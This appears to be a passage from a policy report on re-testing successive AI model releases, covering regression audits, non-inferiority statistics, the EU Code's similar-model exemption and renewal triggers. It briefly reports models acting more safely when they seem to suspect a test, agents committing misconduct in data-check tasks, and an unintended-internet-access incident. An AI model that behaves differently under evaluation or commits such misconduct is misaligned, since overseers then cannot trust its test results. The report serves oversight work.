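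Some updates cause far more regressions than others. A regression is a judgment that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) studied models that rate how well a text answers a search query, using human ratings as the standard. The regression rate was 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, but 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini.

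The paper describes these figures as shares of the earlier model's correct judgments, but the 28.0% is consistent with the paper's accuracy figures only as a share of all judgments. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. With more structured grading questions, the same change of model had a regression rate of only 11.5% and raised overall accuracy.

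The 2.3% is reassuring for anyone who uses Gemini Flash to rate search results, but it doesn't show that the update was minor for other purposes. In Facchini's audit, the bias towards elite founders persisted after the same update and appeared to grow.

### Predicting which cases will fail

Predicting which correct answers an update will lose would take less work than rerunning every case. Sheng and Lu tried to do this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026) for six updates of small open-weight models, all of which raised average accuracy. In one example of a lost answer, Qwen2.5 had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

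No single signal predicted such losses across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best for multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how differently the two models rated the same answer helped more often. Many of these signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear overall gain (1.8 percentage points). The approach fails when the old model's mistakes cancel out the losses that rerouting prevents.

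Overseers also can't use another developer's update to predict which results will change. Cacioli compared the questions whose results changed in a Llama update with those whose results changed in a Qwen update and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.11). For now, an overseer who wants to know which cases a new model gets wrong has to test the model on them.

### How to compare two releases

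In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies group their test cases by risk, run each case several times, and hold back any update that misses the pass mark for a group. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts and several Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable, while answers in a fixed data format changed more. The trial was too small to show how many failures the method would prevent, but grouping by risk keeps a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another.

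Together with the studies of individual cases, their proposal suggests this case-by-case version of a repeat audit:

1. Keep a fixed set of old cases, with the exact prompts, files, settings, marking rules and the old model's answers. Include cases that the old model failed as well as ones it passed.
2. Run the old and new models several times on every case, under the same conditions, or use the old model's saved answers if the provider has retired it.
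3. Compare the results case by case. For each kind of risk, report the gains, the losses and the unclear cases separately.
4. Have a person read the losses, because one dangerous answer can outweigh many small improvements.
5. Add new cases that reflect what the new model can do and how people might misuse it. Report them separately at first, so that the old series stays comparable, and include them in the fixed set for the next release.
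6. Repeat the comparison at every release, so that a setback in a middle version doesn't go unnoticed.

Whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one can depend on which old cases it is tested on. Cacioli found that, among the questions Llama 3 nearly always got right, the next version did reliably worse on 105 and better on none. Among those Llama 3 nearly always got wrong, the next version did better on 163 and worse on none. A hospital that tests a new model only on the old model's mistakes will therefore see mostly gains, and one that tests it only on the old model's successes will see mostly losses.

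The computing cost is modest. Five runs of 500 cases on two models take 5,000 requests, slightly fewer than Facchini used for one audit of one model. Li and colleagues tested 21 models on longer agent tasks for about $1,500 to $2,500, or roughly $100 a model. Reading the losses will often cost more than running the models. Deciding whether the remaining losses are few enough to call the new model no worse than the old one requires a separate statistical test.

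### What a fixed set misses

A fixed test set covers only the situations its authors thought of. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they based their prompts on failures they expected and can't guarantee coverage. Small differences in the situation can change behaviour a great deal. In two tasks from Li and colleagues with almost the same data checks, agents committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A set that contained only the grant renewal would have made the same models look much more honest.

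Published cases can also end up in a new model's training data and make it look better than it is. De Moura and colleagues note this risk for their own tasks, which are older than most of the models they tested. An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some cases private.

A harder problem is that models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, checked the reasoning that models displayed during hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. They seemed to suspect one in 19% of cases with a single reply and 6% of cases where they controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% when it did not.

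This could make a new release look safer without any real improvement. Suppose an old model suspects 10% of tests and its successor 50%, while both have DeepSeek's two rates of unsafe behaviour. The measured rates would be

old model: (0.1 × 24%) + (0.9 × 39%) = 37.5%

new model: (0.5 × 24%) + (0.5 × 39%) = 31.5%.

The new model appears six points safer, although in real use, where neither suspects a test, both would act unsafely 39% of the time.

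That calculation assumes the suspicion causes the better behaviour, which is uncertain. Models may suspect a test most often when the danger is obvious, and they might handle those cases more safely anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and in one case a model wrote that it was probably in a test and then carried out the unsafe action. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

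An overseer should therefore check how often each version appeared to recognise the test, and be suspicious of an improvement if that rate also rose. This works only if the tester can read the model's reasoning. In *SayDo*, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to draw a firm conclusion.

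## Deciding whether old evidence still applies to a new model

Nobody can repeat every slow or expensive test each time a developer releases a model, so an overseer has to decide which old results to keep using. It's best to decide separately for each property of the model, because a new model may handle customers' data exactly as its predecessor did and still be far better at hacking.

### The decision, step by step

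Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers. In the spring it paid specialists to spend six weeks trying to trick the agent into revealing other people's account details, and now the provider offers a successor. The bank could decide whether the specialists' findings still apply as follows:

1. Name the property. "Safety" is too broad to compare, but the bank can compare how often each model reveals account details to someone who has not passed the identity check.
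2. Choose the reference model, an already assessed model with which to compare the new one. Here it is the exact version the specialists attacked, with the same instructions, tools and filters.
3. List the known differences between the two, from the developer's report and by asking the provider. If one of them bears directly on the property (perhaps the new agent can send emails by itself), skip to a new test.
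4. Run cheap comparison tests on both models, such as a few hundred automated attempts to get account details.
5. Apply a margin, chosen before anyone sees the results, for how much worse the new model may be.
6. Reuse the old evidence for this property if the new model passes, and otherwise test afresh. Either way, record the reference model, the results and the reasons.

Developers already use cheap tests to decide where to run expensive ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated tests could identify worrying models before a developer pays for a more demanding assessment. It adds that watching earlier models in use can also provide evidence about risks and safeguards.

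A cheap test is better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says of some of the company's own tests that a low score can help show that a model has not reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not prove that it has. So if the bank's new agent fails the comparison, the bank should pay for a new specialist test before concluding that the agent is unsafe.

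### The EU's rule for similar models

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed official version of this decision. It lets a company that has signed the Code do less for a "similarly safe or safer model". Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose using Anthropic's three model sizes. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, most of the work goes into Opus.

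The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A model can serve as the safe reference for one of these risks if it meets three criteria:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
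- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- After looking for risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
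- On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

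The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model, but the Code gives no figure for this margin.

The word "relevant" in the benchmark condition is important. GPT-5.5's small lead over GPT-5.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index might pass as a minor gain, but its much larger lead on expert hacking tasks means that GPT-5.4 could not have served as its reference for cyberattacks. (The two models could still have been similar enough for another risk.)

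The word "all" also makes the condition stricter than it looks. If a new model is only as capable as the old one, it will still score higher on at least one of five independent benchmarks about 97% of the time by chance. A company therefore needs to allow for some error, but too large an allowance would let a more dangerous model pass.

### Reference models from before the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the Code's publication date as 10 July 2025. A model already on the market by then can be a reference model for a new one without having gone through the Code's assessment. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report, also meets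 the date requirement.

This exception is not very alarming, because the older models used for comparison have been in public use for well over a year, and the company must still have no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. They are also much weaker than today's best models, so a new flagship would fail the benchmark condition against any of them. The exception mostly helps small, cheap models. But a company could use the exception to avoid outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that outsiders had never properly tested.

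### What the rule lifts

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Lifted for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Lifted for the risk in question |
| Regular updates of the Model Report | Lifted if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Lifted |
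| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Lifted if all the company's models qualify |

The company still has to test the new model, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. That report must justify the choice of reference model and the claim that the new model is similar to it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets the rule more generously. It would let a company run lighter tests of its own, simplify its reporting and reduce its monitoring after release. The Code says effort should be proportionate to risk, but Appendix 2 does not exempt a company from monitoring its own models. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with the Code, so a developer should check this part before copying it.

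The main weakness of the rule is that the company decides whether its own model qualifies, and if it decides yes, it no longer has to involve the outside evaluators who might have disagreed. That seems a reasonable way to save evaluators' limited time when the model is a smaller version of a fully tested one, but the AI Office would do well to have outsiders check a sample of the claims made for successor models.

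A reference model can also lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every part of the assessment it had skipped. OpenAI has recently released one main model every 56 days on average, so it could release about three more in that time. If the incident suggests that the newer model's risks are unacceptable too, the Code's ordinary duties to reassess, restrict or withdraw it still apply during the six months.

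### How companies have used the rule

There is little public evidence of the rule in use. OpenAI says in its framework that it will not consider a regular update of the Model Report necessary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". This shows that OpenAI plans to use the rule, but not that it has done so for any particular model. The framework leaves out the Code's requirement that the model qualify for each identified risk, perhaps only for brevity.

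Outsiders may never find out whether a company has used the rule, because one of the duties the rule lifts is the duty to publish. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it judged the risk of Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5, but that does not show that the company claimed an exemption. The AI Office could publish a list of the models exempted under the rule, with the reference model for each, without revealing sensitive test results.

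Buyers already make such comparisons informally. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation* (2026) lists the official documents for models from many developers. Ask Sage found no formal card for xAI's Grok 4.20, so it links to the card for Grok 4.1 and labels it "closest". The link is useful and honestly labelled, but closeness in name or date meets none of the Code's three conditions. Grok 4.20 also broke rules far more often than Grok 4.1 in Li and colleagues' tests.

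### A test for "no worse by more than a margin"

Many comparisons of models conclude that the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of safety, because a small test can miss a large difference. If an old model fails 4 of 20 tasks and a new one fails 8 of 20, the failure rate has doubled, but the difference is not significant.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test instead, in which the tester must show that the difference lies within limits set in advance. An overseer usually needs only the limit on how much less safe the new model can be, since a much safer model is not a concern. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test, and drug trials often use it.

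The tester calculates the largest increase in failures that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

upper bound = (p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the old and new models, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks they were tested on. The figure 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. The new model passes if the upper bound is below the margin.

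Suppose the bank's old agent reveals account details in 20% of 200 attempts and the new one in 22% of another 200. The upper bound is

2 + 1.645 × 4.07 ≈ 8.7 percentage points.

With a margin of 5 points, the new agent fails because the bank can't rule out that it is 5 points worse, though the bank hasn't shown that it is. The bank can run more attempts or commission a new specialist test, but it should not widen the margin to 9 points after seeing the result.

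If the two rates stayed at 20% and 22%, about 1,000 attempts on each agent would bring the bound just below 5 points. But in a new test the measured rates would vary. If 20% and 22% are the true rates, a test of that size would pass only about half the time, so a bank that wants a good chance of passing needs more:

| Margin | Attempts per agent if the measured rates are exactly 20% and 22% | Attempts per agent for an 80% chance of passing if those are the true rates |
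|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 320 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 2,280 |
| 3 points | 9,000 | 20,500 |

Giving both agents the same tasks can make the test much cheaper. Suppose they face the same 200 attempts, and both fail on 36 of them, only the old one on 4 and only the new one on 8. The failure rates are still 20% and 22%, but the agents disagree on only 12 attempts, and the upper bound falls to about 4.8 points:

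2 + 1.645 × √[(12/200 − 0.02²)/200] × 100 ≈ 4.8

The new agent now passes with a fifth of the attempts. This works only if the old model is still available or the bank saved its answer to each attempt.

If the bank requires the agent to pass tests of all five properties, it becomes more likely to reject an acceptable agent, but no more likely to approve an unacceptable one. With an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, an acceptable agent would pass all five only 33% of the time. The bank then needs larger tests, or it can reuse the old evidence for the properties on which the agent passed and retest the others.

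Passing the test also gives no evidence about tricks the test doesn't cover, such as any the specialists may have spent six weeks inventing. This is why the list of known differences comes before the statistics.

### How small steps add up

Each new model can pass a comparison with its predecessor even as the series gets steadily worse. In an invented example, five successive releases each have a failure rate 2 percentage points higher than the one before. The tester runs each model on a separate set of 1,300 tasks and allows a margin of 5 points.

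| Model | Failure rate | Upper bound against the previous model | Upper bound against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | | |
| Release 1 | 22% | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Release 2 | 24% | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Release 3 | 26% | 4.8 points | 8.7 points |
| Release 4 | 28% | 4.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Release 5 | 30% | 4.9 points | 12.8 points |

Every release passes when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth fails 50% more often than the original. At one release every 56 days, this would take about nine months. If the tester always compares with the original instead, the second release does not pass the test and the drift stops there.

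The remedy is to compare each new model with the last fully assessed one until another model has passed a full assessment. This requires saved answers from the last fully assessed model and tasks that stay difficult enough to show a change.

### Whether the Code allows a chain

Suppose a company fully assesses model A, exempts model B because it is similar to A, and then wants to exempt model C because it is similar to B. The Code does not expressly forbid the second exemption, but its wording counts against it. Unless B was on the market before July 2025, it can be a reference only if the company has completed the full assessment for it. The paragraph on lost references describes the steps a company skipped for a similar model as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. If the company skipped parts of B's assessment, it has not completed that assessment, so B can't be the reference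 for C.

The Code exempts similar models from the duty to use outside evaluators, so a company could argue that B met every requirement. That reading is possible, but it would allow the drift shown in the table. The Code also says that its provisions should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favours the stricter reading. The chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, and one sentence in that guidance would settle the question.

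Even the stricter reading allows a slower drift. A company could fully assess each new model, find its risk acceptable and use it as the next reference. This drift is much less worrying, because each full assessment compares the model with a fixed level of acceptable risk as well as with its predecessor.

### What happened with medical devices

The United States has approved medical devices by similarity since 1976. To sell a new moderate-risk device, a manufacturer usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Devices sold before the 1976 law could serve as the first predicates, much as models sold before July 2025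 can be references under the Code.

This system allows chains of comparisons, and some have become very long. In 2010, DePuy recalled its ASR XL metal-on-metal hip implant after many patients needed repeat surgery. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. A manufacturer could defend each comparison as a small step, but together they led to a design that went on sale without a clinical trial.

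The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded in 2011 that clearance by similarity could not reliably screen devices for safety, partly because nobody had systematically assessed the original predicates. It recommended replacing the system, but the FDA kept it and has since encouraged manufacturers to choose predicates with good safety records.

Another problem arises when a predicate, the older device to which a new one was compared, is later recalled. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a surgical mesh for incontinence, in 1999. The FDA had already cleared another mesh by comparison with it, and the recall did not automatically reopen that decision. The EU Code is better on this point because it requires a company to replace a failed reference model or complete the missing assessment within six months.

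### Changes approved in advance

Software changes more often than hip implants do. In 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results would be good enough, and what risks the changes bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

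The law also limits drift. Another manufacturer that later uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one changed under the plan. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for reference models.

The comparison between devices and AI models fails in several ways:

- A hip implant has one intended use, while a general-purpose model has thousands, and two models can be equivalent for one of them and very different for another.
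- An engineer can list what changed in an implant. A developer knows how it changed the training, but may discover only by testing what the new model can do. A plan can therefore fix the tests and margins in advance, but not the changes in ability.
- The FDA decides whether a device is similar enough before it goes on sale. Under the Code, the company decides and gives the AI Office its reasons.
- A faulty implant may take years to reveal itself, and removing it requires surgery. A provider can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, though it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

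Advance plans fit AI systems with one narrow job much better than they fit general-purpose models. Utah and Doctronic, for example, could agree that a new model may renew prescriptions once it passes a fixed set of cases within a fixed margin, and that any addition to the list of drugs needs new approval. For a general-purpose model, a plan could cover a single risk, but the plan should no longer apply if one of the model's abilities suddenly improves.

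### Predicting the results of human trials

Some of the most important evidence comes from experiments with people, which take much longer than benchmarks. To find out whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools such as web search. They then compare how well the groups do on a safer substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as an uplift ratio:

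U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and 2 means that people did twice as well with it. Such trials can take months, so the paper proposes predicting the ratio for a new model from trials on older ones. Researchers would fit an equation of this kind:

predicted U = constant + b₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + b₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

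Each b value measures how much the uplift changed in past trials when a benchmark score rose by one point. For a minor new version, the developer runs the benchmarks and calculates the predicted uplift. It runs a new human trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction crosses a preset threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues have not yet fitted such an equation to real trials.

A simple invented example has one benchmark. Three older models scored 40, 50 and 60 on it, and their uplift ratios were 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. These fit the line

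predicted U = 0.6 + 0.02 × score

so a new model that scores 65 should have an uplift of about 1.9.

To make such a prediction trustworthy, researchers would need:

- trials on more models than the equation has benchmarks, since an equation with as many unknowns as data points can fit anything;
- the same task, similar participants and the same comparison group in each trial;
- benchmark scores for exactly the versions that people used, under the same settings;
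- the number of participants and the spread of results, so that a small trial counts for less.

Almost none of this evidence is public. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published trials, which cover several different tasks. Four do not give the number of participants, one had eight people in each group, and only one released its data.

The existing results also vary too much. In the trial Anthropic reported when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's uplift on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons was 2.1. In a later trial on the same kind of task, its uplift was 1.5. That difference would equal 30 benchmark points on the invented line above.

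Even with better data, the prediction would fail in some foreseeable cases:

- The new model is far stronger than any in the trials. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect that matters for safety, but the highest ratio in their list is 2.5. The equation would be least reliable just where an overseer needs it most.
- People without the model can't do the task at all. The ratio then becomes infinite as soon as the model helps anyone succeed, and no straight line can predict that. The paper treats such a result as a separate warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.
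- The new model's safeguards, tools or interface differ from those in the trials, so people get more or less help from it than its scores suggest.
- The benchmark is saturated, or its questions were in the new model's training data.

The substitute task also adds uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring a substitute to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained. Estimating real danger with the equation therefore requires two uncertain predictions, first from benchmarks to the trial and then from the trial to an actual attack.

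Researchers can check the first prediction without running a new trial by leaving out one of the older models, fitting the equation to the rest and seeing how closely it predicts the omitted result. They should do this for the newest of these models in particular, because the equation will be used to predict later models from earlier ones. Until an equation passes that check, an overseer can use it to decide which new model most urgently needs a human trial, but not to exempt a model from one.

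## Setting dates, triggers and margins for new tests

Anyone who relies on old test results has to decide when to test again. A renewal trigger is a date, event or score that requires new tests, and each type misses things that the others catch.

| Trigger | An existing rule | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The EU Code of Practice requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months | Gradual changes that nobody has noticed | Anything that happens just after a report | Report shortly before a major release |
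| Event | The same Code requires an update after a material change to a model or a serious incident | New abilities, tools and uses, once the company knows of them | Changes and incidents that nobody detects | Describe a change as minor |
| Score | Anthropic's first Risk Report treats a score above 60% on a sabotage test as a reason to doubt its conclusions | A jump in the ability that the test measures | Other abilities, and further progress once the test is saturated | Test with less effort, or redefine the threshold |

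A rule requiring new tests after an incident has no effect until someone notices the incident, which can take a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap in the filters lasted eleven months and led Anthropic to downgrade its February 2026 safety verdict. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a separate mistake gave Claude unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its records after the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. A fixed date prompts a check even if nobody has noticed a problem, though the February verdict came from a periodic report that missed the gap in the filters.

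Scores are easier to monitor, but chance alone can set off the trigger. Suppose the bank from the previous section makes 200 attempts a month to get account details out of its agent, and orders a full test whenever more than 25% succeed. If the true rate stays at 22%, the bank has about a 13% chance of a false alarm each month and about an 80% chance of at least one in a year. When a result exceeds 25%, the bank could repeat the check immediately and order the full test only if the second result also exceeds 25%. That cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 20%, but makes the bank more likely to miss a real increase.

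A developer can also get a low score by accident. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. At the high end of the scale, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, so they no longer work well as triggers.

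Developers can also change their thresholds. Between April and July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. It gave reasons each time, and a revision can be justified if nobody can interpret the existing threshold. But Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. A simple safeguard would be to judge the next model by both the old and new definitions and publish both results.

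### When the EU Code requires an update

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The European Commission gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company itself listed as ending its case has come about.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
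- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier tests, or much better methods of testing have appeared.

The words "or a similar one" in this rule are valuable because they let another company's incident count as a reason to reassess one's own model. The search that uncovered Claude's internet access began with such an incident.

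If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full new assessment and update the report before releasing the change to customers. If the update is needed for another reason, the company has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. The company also judges whether a change is material, so a reviewer should ask for a list of the changes it considered too small to report.

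The six-month rule is a backstop for the company's most capable models on the market. The company need not send the regular update in any of three cases:

1. The model's abilities, behaviour and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

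The first exemption avoids pointless paperwork, but a company can't know whether a model's behaviour has changed unless it checks. For example, GPT-4.1's preferences among founders shifted even though its name stayed the same.

The second exemption makes sense because the new model needs its own report anyway, but releases can be delayed. Suppose a report reaches six months with a stronger model due in three weeks, and the company then delays that model by six weeks, as Anthropic did with its newest model in November 2026. The old report would be about eight months old before the new one arrived. Measure 7.6 does not specify what happens then. The AI Office should treat the exemption as expired once the month has passed.

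The six-month rule may seldom matter for companies that release models quickly. OpenAI never went more than 98 days between main models from August 2025 to September 2026, so none was its newest for six months. Each new model needed a new assessment, but a model loses its regular updates once it is no longer among the company's most capable, even if many customers still use it. For those customers, the event triggers matter far more than the six-month date.

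### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, each report covers the company's models together. It includes every model that is public as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also includes internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (acting against their developer's intentions) or from automated research. These include, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

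In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and the explanation of why the company decided to proceed. They mainly object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic has since allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request a review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

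| Report | Evidence runs to | Published | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | Mostly 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| First Risk Report | Date of publication, under the rule at the time | 24 February 2026 | None in principle |
| Second Risk Report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the company's models as of summer 2025. According to the full text (Anthropic, 2025), the company finished the main draft and sent it to reviewers on 20 August. Part of the two-month delay before publication therefore allowed for an independent check, which is a better use of the time than waiting for a publication slot.

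The first full report, which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, was formally up to date but fell behind the day it came out. That day, Anthropic began internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose test scores it later called a "striking leap". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered the new model six weeks later, on 7 April, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The current policy requires such an analysis within 30 days for a much riskier internal model, but the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model qualifies.

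Outside review took longer. METR (2026) published its assessment of the section on automated research on 8 May, 73 days after the first report. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, because newer evidence, including its own tests, supported it. That conclusion covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by then some customers already had Mythos Preview. An overseer reading such a review should note which model it covers and whether the reviewers accept the company's evidence or only its conclusion.

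The August report shows that a report can take account of events after its coverage date. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorized access on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both dates fall after the guaranteed coverage ended, but the company still cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Claude Opus 5, whose card is dated 24 July, also fell outside the guaranteed period.

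Eighteen days after the August Risk Report, Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. The card repeated the "low" rating for misalignment and referred readers to the August report. By 5 December the report's coverage date was 143 days old, and the next report was not due until mid-February 2027. A buyer of Anthropic's newest model should therefore start with its system card and use the Risk Report to learn about the company's monitoring and security, which change less with a new release.

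### How long the interval can be

An overseer can use the rate at which models improve to estimate how often to test them. Let M be the safety margin, the distance between a measured result and the level judged dangerous, and let g be the growth per year. Each test takes time T, and reporting the result takes time R.

If a new test starts after an interval I, the overseer relies on the old result until the new one arrives. By then the old result is I + T + R old, counted from the start of the test, when the tester fixed the version. Growth over that time must not exceed the margin:

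g × (I + T + R) ≤ M

I ≤ M/g − T − R

With a margin of 7 ECI points, growth of 14 points a year, and one month each for testing and reporting, this gives

I ≤ 6 months − 1 month − 1 month = 4 months.

If tests ran annually, the evidence would be up to 14 months old when new results replaced it. By then, the frontier would have moved about 16 points, more than twice the margin.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. In this table, 14 points is the industry average since September 2024, and 28 is double that. 20 and 35 are the ends of the estimated range for Anthropic between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

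| Growth per year | Time until growth uses up 7 points | Longest interval between tests | Growth before new results on an annual cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 6.0 months | 4.0 months | 16 points |
| 20 points | 4.2 months | 2.2 months | 23 points |
| 28 points | 3.0 months | 1.0 month | 33 points |
| 35 points | 2.4 months | 0.4 months | 41 points |

At the highest rate, a new test would have to start about every 12 days, long before the previous one had finished. Testing and reporting take up most of the available time, so speeding them up would help more than scheduling more tests. If they took one month in total instead of two, the longest allowable interval between tests at that rate would rise from 0.4 to 1.4 months. If M/g is smaller than T + R, no schedule is fast enough, and the overseer needs a larger margin or has to restrict the model before the results arrive.

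Under Anthropic's schedule, evidence can become about seven months old, because a report can be 30 days behind when it appears and the next one can take another six months. At 14 points a year, that is about 8 points of growth. The company's off-cycle analyses reduce this risk if it publishes them promptly.

Measurement error shortens the interval further. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Fable 5 suggests that a model could plausibly be 3.25 points more capable than its score indicates. Reserving that much of the 7 points leaves 3.75 for growth, which would take 3.2 months at 14 points a year. Subtracting two months for testing and reporting leaves a longest interval of only 1.2 months.

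### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes steady growth, but models improve in jumps. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra alone would have used up the 7-point margin less than halfway through a four-month interval. A major release should trigger a new test regardless of the schedule, and four months should be the longest wait between tests.

The ECI is also only a stand-in for any dangerous ability. The August Risk Report covers Model 2, an internal Anthropic system that the company does not plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that it scored only 1.5 points above the company's earlier models on Anthropic's own version of the index. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the usual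 range of general skills. An overseer who watched only the index would have seen about five weeks of average progress and missed the larger gain in research ability, which could speed up the next models.

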